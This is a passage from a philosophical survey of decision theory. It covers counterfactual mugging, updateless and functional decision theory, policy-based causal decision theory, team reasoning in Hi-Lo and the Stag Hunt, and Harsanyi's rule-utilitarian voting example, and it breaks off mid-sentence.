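It can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, because acquiring it is itself an act with consequences. In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational. Under its influence, he tells the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but it would be strange to say that what he does under its influence is rational.

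A defender of the act-level rule can treat the hitchhiker in the same way. If the traveller could take a pill in the desert that would make him pay later, then under the rule he should take it, but paying would still be a mistake. Gauthier admits that this position contains no contradiction. He objects that it makes rationality self-defeating, since a rational agent has to become irrational to get what she wants. He also rejects a comparison with belief that seems to support the position. A false belief can be useful but is still false, because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how we reason. Gauthier denies that having the best consequences from now on is a comparable standard for acts.

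Gauthier's own account is partly open to the same complaint. An agent who accepts it still can't make an apocalyptic threat that would benefit her, or give the unconditional assurance that was worth 6.4. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee the best expected result from every point in time. His objection to the act-level rule is therefore that it is self-defeating more often than necessary.

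### Is resolution either irrational or idle?

Critics of resolute choice ask what the agent prefers when the time comes to act. If she still prefers to depart from the plan, following it means choosing something she likes less, which seems irrational. If she now prefers to follow it, perhaps because she takes pride in keeping her resolutions, the act-level rule already requires her to do so, and her resolution seems to add nothing.

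Suppose an agent goes to a bar planning not to drink, and keeps to the plan even though she now prefers to drink. McClennen replies that calling her irrational assumes separability, which here means that her present preference settles what she should do, whatever plan brought her to the bar. He thinks the plan is relevant because both her earlier and later selves benefit from her being able to keep it. A critic can answer that she is already at the bar, so she can no longer stay at home. McClennen can say that an agent who reasoned like that would never have gone, but this seems to show only that being resolute is beneficial. Whether she now has a reason not to drink is still in dispute.

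Gauthier similarly replies that the farmer may well prefer the consequences of refusing to help, but her reasons need not come directly from those consequences. If they did, she could not have given the assurance that got her help with her own harvest. Again, a critic can accept this claim about the assurance but reject the conclusion about the act.

Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that there is rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it. He also holds that an agent should consider how she will see things when the plan is complete. If she would then regret having abandoned it, that normally counts in favour of keeping it.

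In Warren Quinn's case of the self-torturer, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the next step, although the highest settings are excruciating. If he plans to stop at a low setting but revises the plan whenever he prefers one more step, he will end up in agony and regret it. Bratman therefore thinks he should keep to his plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that he needs a plan. They think he only needs to stop in time, because a worthwhile long-term goal permits him to pass up what would be best at a given moment.

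Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin. Someone who received the million and then didn't drink would have nothing to regret the next day, since she would be rich and well. The no-regret condition therefore gives her no reason to drink, and if she foresees this she will struggle to form the intention. The hitchhiker who keeps his $1,000 seems to have nothing to regret either. Bratman's view doesn't require anyone to drink a toxin for no further benefit, but it isn't obvious that a hitchhiker who followed it would be rescued.

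In later work, Bratman has moved away from the idea that a resolute agent acts against her present preferences. He suggests that when rationality requires her to keep to a plan, there may be rational pressure on her to change those preferences. Her resolution would then be part of the reason for the change. But once her preferences had changed, the act-level rule would also recommend keeping to the plan.

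## The case for choosing a policy from the prior

Resolute choice requires a plan that the agent has actually made, and Gauthier's test requires an assurance or threat that she has actually given. Some decision theorists drop this requirement. They think she should follow the policy that her prior would have favoured, even if she had never thought about the problem until she was in it. This way of choosing is updateless because she still ranks policies by her prior probabilities after making her observations, and uses the observations only to look up which act the best policy prescribes.

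### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, a case Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, separates this view from resolute choice. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and he now explains the game to her for the first time and asks for the money.

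Under the act-level rule she should refuse, and CDT and EDT agree about this. She knows that the coin landed tails, so paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. If the predictor is always right, the prior values of the two policies are:

pay after tails: ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

refuse after tails: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

An updateless agent therefore pays, and she would do so even if the predictor were much less reliable. If he is right with probability r, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r), so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505. The proof that acts and policies agree doesn't apply here, because what she receives after heads depends on the act her policy assigns to tails.

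It is harder to accept that she should pay than that the hitchhiker should. The hitchhiker is alive because he is someone who pays, whereas the agent who pays after tails has received nothing and never will. Even if she had promised in advance to pay, she would not have to keep the promise under Gauthier's test, because keeping it would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never made it. So anyone who argues that she should pay has to give weight to money that she could have won only if the coin had landed heads.

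An updateless agent doesn't have to pay everyone who claims to have tossed a coin. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett considers a swindler who keeps tossing until the coin lands tails and then asks for money. This is a different decision problem, in which a policy of paying never wins anything, so an updateless agent who knows what the swindler is doing refuses.

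Someone who accepts CDT or EDT would refuse to pay after tails but might still wish she had committed to paying. As an article on LessWrong explains, the two theories differ about how early she would have had to commit. Suppose the predictor scans her and runs a copy. An evidential agent would commit at any time before seeing the coin, because her decision is evidence about what the copy does. A causal agent would commit only before the scan, because nothing she does afterwards can affect the copy. "The policy she would have committed to" is therefore ambiguous until we specify when she commits and how she evaluates policies.

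### Cohesive expected utility

The rule that Meacham constructed to keep Eve in the Garden settles both matters. He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy S assigns an available act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her current probabilities, her current utilities and the acts open to her. Let P₀ and u₀ be her initial probabilities and utilities. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy is

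CoEU(S) = Σ_w P₀(w : S) · u₀(w)

and she should perform the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. The colon stands for the supposition that she follows S, which she can make in two ways:

- In the evidential version, P₀(w : S) is the probability of w conditional on her following S.
- In the causal version, it is the probability of w after imaging on S. Imaging takes the probability of each world where she doesn't follow S and moves it to the most similar worlds where she does, leaving alone whatever her strategy doesn't influence.

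The evidential and causal versions disagree about Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, so choosing from the prior doesn't by itself make someone a one-boxer. Following a one-boxing strategy is still good evidence that the opaque box is full, so the evidential version recommends taking one box. The causal version recommends taking both because no strategy the agent chooses can influence the prediction.

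Cohesive decision theory requires no willpower or earlier planning. The agent still uses what she has learned, because the strategy assigns an act to each decision problem, and her current probabilities are part of the problem. For example, she takes an umbrella if the forecast is for rain and leaves it at home if the forecast is for sun.

A natural complaint is that she should do what is reasonable by her current probabilities, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising present expected utility, the complaint assumes what it is meant to show. If it means following cohesive decision theory, she is already doing what is reasonable by her current probabilities. This answers the complaint without giving her a reason to prefer his theory. For that he relies on how well its recommendations match our intuitions about cases, and they don't always match. (He also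 leaves open whose initial probabilities to use, which is a serious problem in its own right.)

### Transparent Newcomb

In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. According to CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes, since this gets her $1,000 more whatever she sees. A reliable predictor will expect this and leave the million out.

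The predictor's rule has to be stated carefully, because what the agent sees depends on the prediction and what she does may depend on what she sees. In Meacham's version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent will take one box. Suppose an agent would take both boxes if she saw the million, but only the empty box if she didn't. Either prediction would then be false, and Meacham excludes such agents from the game. If an agent would instead take one box on seeing the million and both on not seeing it, either prediction would be true, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

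One could also use a simpler rule, under which the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the four policies earn:

| If the million is there | If it isn't | Meacham's rule | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take one box | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
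| Take both | Take one box | Can't play | $0 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under either rule, the best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when the agent can see the million. The rules differ when she finds the box empty because the predictor has made a rare mistake. Under Meacham's rule she should take only the empty box and get nothing, because a policy of taking both would have cost her the million in the usual case. Under the simpler rule she can take both, and she should, because this gains her $1,000 whenever the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty.

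Transparent Newcomb also supports an argument about how decision rules rate themselves. Following Brian Skyrms, Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks best. He considers only agents who expect to update in the usual way, keep the same utilities and go on following the rule. Before she sees the boxes, such an evidential agent should rank always taking one box above following EDT once she has seen them. EDT therefore isn't self-recommending in this case, but the evidential version of cohesive decision theory is, because it ranks strategies the same way before and after she looks. Defenders of EDT can accept this and reply that she has better information once she has looked.

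### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai described updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009, independently of this academic work. Dai treats the agent as an algorithm that receives an input and returns an output. Write E[U | X] for the expected utility given X. For an agent who observes o, EDT and Dai's original theory, now known as UDT1, can be written as:

EDT: choose the act a that maximises E[U | I observe o and do a]

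UDT1: choose the act a that maximises E[U | my algorithm returns a on input o]

Under UDT1, the agent considers what her algorithm does with the input "tails" without assuming that the coin landed tails. In counterfactual mugging, returning "pay" on that input has a prior value of $4,950, so she pays.

Refusing to update can also save an agent from being exploited. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the system perfectly. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the system would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. Once the message arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one.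 EDT therefore recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

Judged from the prior, however, a system that would pay loses $100 million if there is no scandal and $150 million if there is, for an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. A system that would refuse has an expected loss of only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. UDT1 conditions on the system's output but not on the arrival of the message, so it recommends refusing.

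### From UDT1 to UDT1.1

UDT1 evaluates the output for one input at a time, and Dai noticed that this can leave an agent unable to coordinate with herself. Suppose two identical copies of an agent sit in separate rooms. One sees the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must answer A or B. Both get $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

The copy who sees 1 has to estimate what her algorithm returns on input 2. If she thinks it is equally likely to return A or B on input 2, whatever it returns on input 1, both answers have an expected value of $5 to her. Suppose she breaks ties alphabetically and answers A. The other copy reasons the same way and also answers A, so neither gets anything.

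Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is to optimise the whole input-output map:

UDT1.1: choose the map π that maximises E[U | my algorithm implements π], then return π(o)

This example has four maps. The two that give different answers to 1 and 2 are worth $10 to each copy, and the two that give the same answer are worth nothing. The agent still has to break a tie, but now between complete maps. Both copies break it in the same way and select the same map, so one answers A and the other B.

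One can object that UDT1 would have worked with suitable beliefs. If the agent were fairly confident that her algorithm returns A on input 1 and B on input 2, the copy who sees 1 would answer A, the copy who sees 2 would answer B, and her beliefs would be true. Suitable beliefs would also work in the earlier coin game, in which the agent asks for $10 or $20 and gets nothing unless she would have asked for the same amount if the coin had landed the other way. LessWrong's article says only that UDT1 *can* choose $10 there, depending on its prior.

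The objection is right that UDT1 doesn't have to fail. But in the coin game, believing that she asks for $10 on the other side can also make it true, and UDT1 gives her no way to move from one set of self-confirming beliefs to a better one. UDT1.1 avoids this by having her compare the maps directly, but that takes much more computation. With 20 possible inputs and two outputs for each, she has to compare 2²⁰ maps, or just over a million.

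### Functional decision theory

UDT combines two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein discuss separately. The first is that an agent should choose policies instead of acts. The second is that when she considers an option, she should suppose that her decision algorithm outputs that option wherever it runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the second idea into functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. In FDT, a decision is the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places, such as the agent's brain and a predictor's simulation of it.

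Barnett sets out the difference from CDT using causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Setting a variable to a value, written "do", means cutting it off from its own causes and tracing what follows from it. For outcomes x, the expected utility of an act a is:

CDT: Σ_x P(x | do(my act = a)) · u(x)

FDT: Σ_x P(x | do(my decision function's output = a)) · u(x)

Functional decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because changing the output of the agent's decision function also changes the output of the predictor's simulation, while changing the act alone would not change the prediction. It recommends cooperating with an identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason.

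An FDT agent doesn't treat every correlation this way. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's decision function, so she holds the lesion fixed and smokes if she enjoys smoking. On the usual reading, an EDT agent wouldn't smoke, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion.

This claim about functions is independent of the choice between acts and policies. To see this, suppose that the predictor has already scanned the agent and that she can apply either idea without the other:

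| What she ranks | What she supposes to vary | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, after updating | Her physical act | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Acts, after updating | Her function's output | One box | Refuse |
| Policies, from the prior | Her physical behaviour after the scan | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Policies, from the prior | Her function's input-output map | One box | Pay |

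An agent who varies her function's output but has updated on tails has no reason to pay, because the $10,000 is already lost whatever her function returns. An agent who ranks policies causally after the scan has no reason either, because the prediction is fixed. To have a reason to pay, an agent must both vary her function's output and rank policies from the prior. FDT as its defenders present it includes both ideas, since they don't let the agent treat the million she can see in transparent Newcomb as fixed.

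A decision function can also have consequences through people who followed it in the past. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. His own choice can't change the fact that he exists, but under FDT he considers what follows from a recommendation that his father also acted on.

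### Supposing a mathematical impossibility

The main technical objection to FDT is that it requires the agent to suppose something impossible. A mathematical function has exactly one output for each input, so if the agent's function returns "one box", it could not have returned "both boxes", just as seven could not have been even. To compare her options, she has to work out what would be true if it had returned "both boxes", and it isn't clear that there is an answer.

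Schwarz gives several reasons for doubt. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasons like this, she can derive both that the opaque box would be empty if her function returned "both boxes" and that it would be full. Barnett points out that she could then justify any act by deriving an arbitrarily high value for it. She might block these derivations by refusing to draw some logical consequences, but Schwarz thinks her revised beliefs would then violate the laws of probability. He also asks whether she should hold the function's outputs for other problems fixed when she supposes a different output for this one. If she doesn't, she might choose an act here because of its advantages in other problems.

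Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. People reason sensibly about mathematical claims they haven't settled, and causal decision theory relies on causation, which philosophers haven't analysed precisely either. Barnett grants the comparison with causation. But a causal decision theorist who takes one box only has to suppose that she takes both, which she could have done.

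The problem is worse when the predictor doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's function. Suppose he uses a simplified model of her that is right 95 per cent of the time. The model is a different function with its own fixed output. Mathematics doesn't determine what the model would have returned if her function had returned something else, so critics conclude that FDT yields no recommendation even in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

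She could instead ask what she would *expect* the model to return on learning that her function returns "both boxes". That question has an answer, but the answer relies on correlation, as EDT does. Learning that her function returns "smoke" would also lead her to expect the lesion, so she would have to give up smoking, a result FDT was supposed to avoid. Dai's preferred approach is closer to this one. According to a remark by Soares quoted in LessWrong's article, Dai would have the agent condition on her output while she is still uncertain what it is. She can then give each output a positive probability and needn't suppose anything she knows to be impossible. This requires a theory of probability for mathematical claims, which the article describes as unfinished.

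### A pragmatic version of FDT

A pragmatic version of FDT from 2026 does without a general account of impossible suppositions. The agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. She then looks for other processes that compute the same thing as her own decision process, up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs. She finds them by ordinary means, such as inspecting code, testing both processes on many inputs or checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. For each likely match, she works out which input-output map would be best if it also governed the other process, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If no match offers an improvement, she does what CDT recommends.

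In Newcomb's problem, suppose an agent gives probability q to the predictor having run a matching process, and thinks that otherwise the prediction has nothing to do with her choice. Taking one box instead of both gains her $1,000,000 with probability q and costs her $1,000 for certain, so she should take one box whenever q is above 0.001. If the predictor only checked whether she has a gene common among two-boxers, she will find no matching process, so she takes both boxes.

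The relabelling helps with a puzzle from the philosopher William MacAskill. Two calculators are identical except that one prints a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. Whether they compute the same function seems to depend on what the minus sign means. The pragmatic agent needn't decide, because she can predict either calculator's output by translating the other's.

This makes FDT easier to apply but doesn't entirely remove the original difficulty. When she evaluates the maps she won't choose, she still supposes that her process and its match return something they don't. She avoids contradictions by limiting what she infers from that supposition. A predictor who rewarded her for choosing her second-best option could defeat the method. Her choice also depends on how good she is at finding matches, so two agents with the same information and desires might act differently.

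### Policy-based causal decision theory

Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't simply suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box. That may be false, but it isn't impossible. Barnett builds a theory on a similar idea, policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT). The agent's policy is a physical thing, namely the earliest object that faithfully implements her decision procedure. For an AI system this might be its original source code, even if someone first wrote the code on a napkin, and for a human it would be some collection of neurons. The expected utility of an act a is then

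PCDT: Σ_x P(x | do(my policy = do a in this problem)) · u(x)

In Newcomb's problem, the policy exists before the prediction and causes both the prediction and the act, so PCDT recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the policy doesn't cause the lesion, so PCDT recommends smoking. In each case the agent supposes that she has a different decision function, which is possible, rather than that her actual function has a different output.

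Because the links are causal, it matters how two agents came to run the same algorithm. Suppose a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing is the policy of both agents, so each can treat the other's behaviour as an effect of its own policy. If the professor had only told the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happened to choose the same one, there would be two separate policies and neither agent could treat the other's behaviour this way, whereas under FDT the two cases are alike.

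It also matters when the policy came into existence. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has taken an AI system's original source code and may threaten the system with a computer virus. The virus would cost each of them $150 million unless the system paid him $100 million, and he will use it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system still has time to modify itself so that it would refuse. If it treats the probability of the threat as fixed at p, its expected loss is $150 million × p if it modifies itself and $100 million × p if it doesn't, so CDT recommends against the modification. Soares and Fallenstein think that a policy-level version of CDT has the same fault, because the system cannot causally influence the researcher's copy. Barnett disagrees, because the original source code is the policy and the researcher's prediction is one of its effects. PCDT therefore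 recommends the modification. But if a predictor relied only on facts from before the policy existed, as when the prediction precedes the agent's birth, PCDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands after the agent has her policy and before she acts. PCDT's formula leaves open whether she should take the result into account when she evaluates policies. Barnett decides that she should ignore everything she observes in that interval, so she pays. Barnett admits to having no compelling argument for this in the mugging case, but defends it by pointing out that the same practice gets the hitchhiker out of the desert. That is only limited support, because the hitchhiker, unlike the agent who pays the mugger, receives something for his money.

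An agent who tries to follow the best policy from the prior may have failed to follow it in the past. In an example that Barnett adapts from Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year. She can't remember whether she did, and thinks the probability is p. The best complete policy was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Meacham's rule requires her to evaluate complete policies on the assumption that she has followed them, so under this rule it seems she should join even when she is nearly sure that she forgot to preregister. But her expected gain from joining is 100p − 50 dollars, so at p = 0.2 she should expect to lose $30.

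Barnett avoids this by letting the policy determine only the present act, so that PCDT, like CDT, recommends joining only if p is at least 0.5. This may seem ad hoc, since a policy could just as well determine the earlier act too. Barnett replies that if the agent is unsure whether she preregistered, her policy can't have determined whether she did. PCDT therefore tells her to ignore the result of a coin toss she has seen, but to take account of uncertainty about her own past acts. She can apply it only after deciding which earlier events her policy controls.

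## The case for choosing jointly with other agents

UDT1.1 lets two copies of an agent coordinate by having each compare complete input-output maps. Two strangers can face a similar coordination problem without sharing an algorithm or a prior. Some philosophers and economists think the strangers should compare joint policies, and each should then do her part in the best one.

### Hi-Lo

In the game called Hi-Lo, two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. If one player thinks that the other will choose High with probability p, her expected utilities are:

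High: 2p

Low: 1 − p

High is better only when p is above 1/3. Most people find High the obvious choice, but this calculation doesn't explain why p should be that high. The other player is in the same position and has reason to choose High only if she expects the first player to choose it. The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only her own. Both players choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low.

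A player with no evidence about the other player might start by assuming that the other is equally likely to choose High or Low, which gives High an expected payoff of 1 and Low 1/2. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, call this argument fallacious. If it were sound, the other player would use it too and would certainly choose High, contrary to the assumption of equal chances. The corrected belief also favours High, so the mistake may do no harm, but she can't justify her choice by a belief that her own argument refutes.

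Caring about each other doesn't help the players either. They always receive the same amount, so any weighted average of their payoffs is still 2, 1 or 0.

A rule that ranks pairs of acts doesn't need a value for p. It selects the pair in which both players choose High, because that pair is worth 2 to each player and every other pair is worth less.

### Team reasoning

According to Gold's *Team Reasoning*, the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed theories of team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She looks for the combination of acts that is best for the group and then performs her part. *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* calls this an agency transformation, because it changes who is choosing, and contrasts it with changing the payoffs. Most team reasoning theorists think no credible change in the payoffs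 could produce the same recommendations.

Hi-Lo is an easy case because both players know what they want and lose little by making a mistake. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. In one version, they get 9 each if both hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8. A team of two should hunt the stag, but a hunter who doubts her partner risks getting nothing if she does.

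Bacharach dealt with this doubt by introducing a probability ω that any given player thinks as a member of the team. Suppose that players who don't think this way hunt hares, and that the team wants to maximise the sum of the payoffs. If team reasoners hunt the stag, the expected total is

18ω² + 16ω(1 − ω) + 14(1 − ω)² = 14 − 12ω + 16ω²

If they hunt hares, it is 14. Hunting the stag is therefore better when ω is above 3/4. Choosing jointly still requires a belief about the other player, but now about how she reasons.

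Bacharach and Sugden disagree about how much a team reasoner should risk. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the defector gets 5. If the team's goal is the sum of payoffs, one-sided cooperation is worth 5 and mutual defection only 2, so Bacharach's team reasoner would cooperate even with someone she knew would defect. Sugden's would not, because he thinks people should reason as a team only when they have assurance that the others will too, and only for goals that benefit everyone involved. In his later work, any convention that benefits everyone can count as a solution, even if a better one is available. By that standard, two players who both choose Low in Hi-Lo may be reasoning correctly as a team, so the later theory loses the advantage of always selecting High.

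### When should an agent think as a member of a group?

Both theorists deny that instrumental rationality can answer this question. Bacharach holds that whether a person thinks as a group member is a psychological matter, which depends on how they see the situation. Sugden thinks people can choose to think this way, but says they can't judge that choice by how well it achieves goals until they have settled whose goals those are.

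The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to determine which unit should act. She pointed out that an individual can see that a group she belongs to could bring about results she prefers to any she could achieve alone. This seems a good reason to join in, but Gold and Colman point out that it depends on judging the group by the individual's preferences, and once groups can be agents it is unclear why those preferences should have priority. It may also fail to settle the individual's choice. If joining in benefits a selfish player only when the other player joins in too, she faces the same uncertainty in choosing how to reason as she did in choosing between High and Low.

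Gold and Colman compare this with the dispute about choices over time. A person makes each decision at a particular moment, but most people don't conclude that her aims at that moment should override those of her whole life. So the fact that individuals make decisions may not show that individual aims should override a group's. Hedden would reject the claim about a person's aims over time, because he thinks rationality concerns the agent at a moment. Gold and Colman suspect that any requirement to think as a group must come from morality. If they are right, team reasoning shows what is rational for someone who already identifies with a group, but anyone who doesn't is free to reason alone.

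### Testing team reasoning against its rivals

Gold and Colman report that virtually everyone chooses High in experiments with Hi-Lo. This shows that people solve the problem, but several other theories predict the same choice. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a "level-1" player responds to a partner who chooses at random, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as if her partner could foresee her choice and would make the best reply. In social projection theory, she expects others to choose as she does. The three games above separate most of these theories:

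| | Hi-Lo | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reasoning, if both are sure to use it | High | Stag | Cooperate |
| Level-1 reasoning | High | Hare | Defect |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | High | Stag | Defect |
| Social projection | High | Stag | Cooperate |

Radzvilas describes two versions of Hi-Lo that Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues ran. If both players chose High, each received 10. If both chose Low, each received 9 in one version and 1 in the other. A level-1 reasoner, who expects her partner to choose at random, should choose High in both versions, since even when matching on Low yields 9, her expected payoff is 5 from High and 4.5 from Low. Team reasoning also recommends High, so neither version can distinguish it from level-1 reasoning.

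Bardsley's group also used games in which the options paid the same and differed only in their labels. Some participants picked whichever option they liked, others guessed what someone else had picked, and others tried to match a partner. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, people trying to match should favour the options that others tend to pick anyway. Team reasoners should look for an option that stands out clearly enough for both partners to find it, even if few people would pick it for its own sake. One of the group's two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

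The evidence for strong Stackelberg reasoning is similarly mixed. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* reports results in its favour, but also cites evidence that team reasoning and level-1 reasoning influence players, and that players often consider two or more of these methods before deciding. People probably don't have a single way of coordinating. Even if they did, the experiments wouldn't show whether they ought to reason that way.

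### Regan's argument

Similar problems had already arisen in moral philosophy. Act utilitarianism is the view that each person should perform the act with the best consequences for everyone. Suppose two act utilitarians play Hi-Lo and both choose Low. Neither could have done better given the other's choice, because switching to High alone would have reduced the total from 2 to 0. Both have done what act utilitarianism requires, although they would have produced 4 if both had chosen High.

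In 1980, the philosopher Donald Regan argued that every moral theory concerned only with which acts people perform has this problem. He wanted a theory to guarantee that the people who satisfy it, whether everyone or only some, together produce the best result possible given what the rest do.

In Hi-Lo, two players produce a total of 4 if both choose High, 2 if both choose Low, and 0 otherwise. The game shows why a theory about acts alone can't guarantee both that each player does the best she can given the other's choice and that the two do the best they can together. If the first player chooses Low, the second produces 2 by choosing Low and 0 by choosing High, so the theory must permit her to choose Low. The same holds for the first player if the second chooses Low. Two players who both choose Low therefore satisfy the theory but produce 2 instead of 4. A theory that required everyone to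 choose High regardless would avoid this result, but it would make a player whose partner was certain to choose Low produce 0 instead of 2.

Regan's alternative, cooperative utilitarianism, also concerns how people decide. Each person should cooperate with whoever is willing, and together they should produce the best consequences they can given how non-cooperators behave. Each person has to find out who is willing, predict what the others will do, and then work out their own part in the best joint plan. Two cooperators who recognise each other will choose High, and a cooperator whose partner is bound to choose Low will also choose Low.

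This meets both of Regan's conditions, but only by requiring people to identify one another correctly. Two strangers in separate rooms may be unable to do that. If each has to guess whether the other is a cooperator, they again need something like Bacharach's ω.

### Harsanyi's voters

The economist John Harsanyi drew a similar contrast with an example about voting. A thousand people strongly favour a measure, and 800 are expected to vote against it. Voting is a minor inconvenience. The measure needs a simple majority, so at least 801 of its supporters must vote for it to pass.

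An act utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given. In Harsanyi's voting example, she votes for a measure only if she thinks her vote will be decisive, which requires exactly 800 other supporters to turn out. Since this is very unlikely, most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. A rule utilitarian instead chooses a rule on the assumption that all rule utilitarians will follow it. If the only options are that all of them vote or none of them do, they all vote and the measure passes.

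Harsanyi notes that this result assumes that the rule can't involve chance. Suppose the measure is worth 100,000 in total and each supporter's trip to the polls costs 1. If each supporter votes with probability q, the expected value is

V(q) = 100,000 × P(at least 801 vote) − 1,000q

A value of 0.801 for q would bring out 801 people on average, but the measure would then fail nearly half the time. The best value is about 0.848, which leaves a failure risk of roughly 3 in 100,000:

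| Joint policy | Expected votes in favour | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody votes | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone votes | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Each votes with probability 0.848 | 848 | about 99,150 |
| 801 named people vote | 801 | 99,199 |

The last policy is the best, but Harsanyi's rule utilitarians must all follow the same strategy, so they could use that policy only if they had some way to tell themselves apart, such as a public list of names.

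The best randomised rule is less opposed to act utilitarianism than Harsanyi's contrast suggests. Raising q slightly changes the expected value at the rate

1,000 × [100,000 × P(exactly 800 of the other 999 vote) − 1]

At the best value of q this is zero, so each supporter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being decisive. At exactly that chance, an act utilitarian is indifferent between voting and staying at home, so she could follow the rule without doing anything she thought worse. But if she expected nobody else to vote, she would stay at home too, and under her theory she has no way to move the group from one pattern to the other.

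*Consequentialism and voting* objects that Harsanyi also exaggerates how confident an act utilitarian needs to be that others will vote. In another of his examples, the measure passes only if all 1,000 people vote for it, and he says each will vote only if she is reasonably sure that the rest will. If the measure is worth 2,000 and each vote costs 1, she should vote whenever the chance that all the others vote is at least 1/2,000. This is right about the individual's calculation, but a commenter on the same page points out that it doesn't guarantee a good result. Act utilitarians could settle into a pattern in which each votes with probability 2,000^(−1/999), or about 0.992. About 992 would then vote, and the measure would nearly always fail.

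Requiring everyone to vote also has risks. If there is more than an even chance that somebody falls ill or forgets, the group does better on average by staying at home. With 1,000 voters, an independent risk of 0.07 per cent each is enough to make the chance more than even. The example shows how badly a joint policy can go wrong if we choose it assuming perfect compliance. It doesn't refute rule utilitarianism, because a rule utilitarian who knew the risk would choose a different rule.

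Some evidence suggests that people vote as if they belonged to such groups. *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* applies a model based on Harsanyi's idea to referenda on liquor laws in Texas. The model fits the data well, and better than one in which people vote simply to express their views. But the data it fits are turnout figures, and people could vote in the same numbers for other reasons.

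Harsanyi thought the main advantage of rule utilitarianism was its effect on what people expect. One broken promise does little damage to trust, so an act utilitarian may break a promise for a small gain. A rule utilitarian also considers what would happen if everyone knew that such promises could be broken. Her reason for keeping a promise resembles the hitchhiker's reason for paying the driver, except that she is concerned with everyone's welfare.

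### Kantian optimisation

Utilitarians share a goal, but people can also choose jointly when each cares only about herself. The economist John Roemer calls his version Kantian optimisation, after Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will to become universal laws. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer 2015) gives cooperators ordinary preferences and changes only how they optimise. Roemer (2018) contrasts a Nash player, who asks what is best for her given what others are doing, with a Kantian player, who asks which single strategy she would most like everyone to play.

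Suppose that two people fish in the same lake. If they catch x₁ and x₂, their payoffs are

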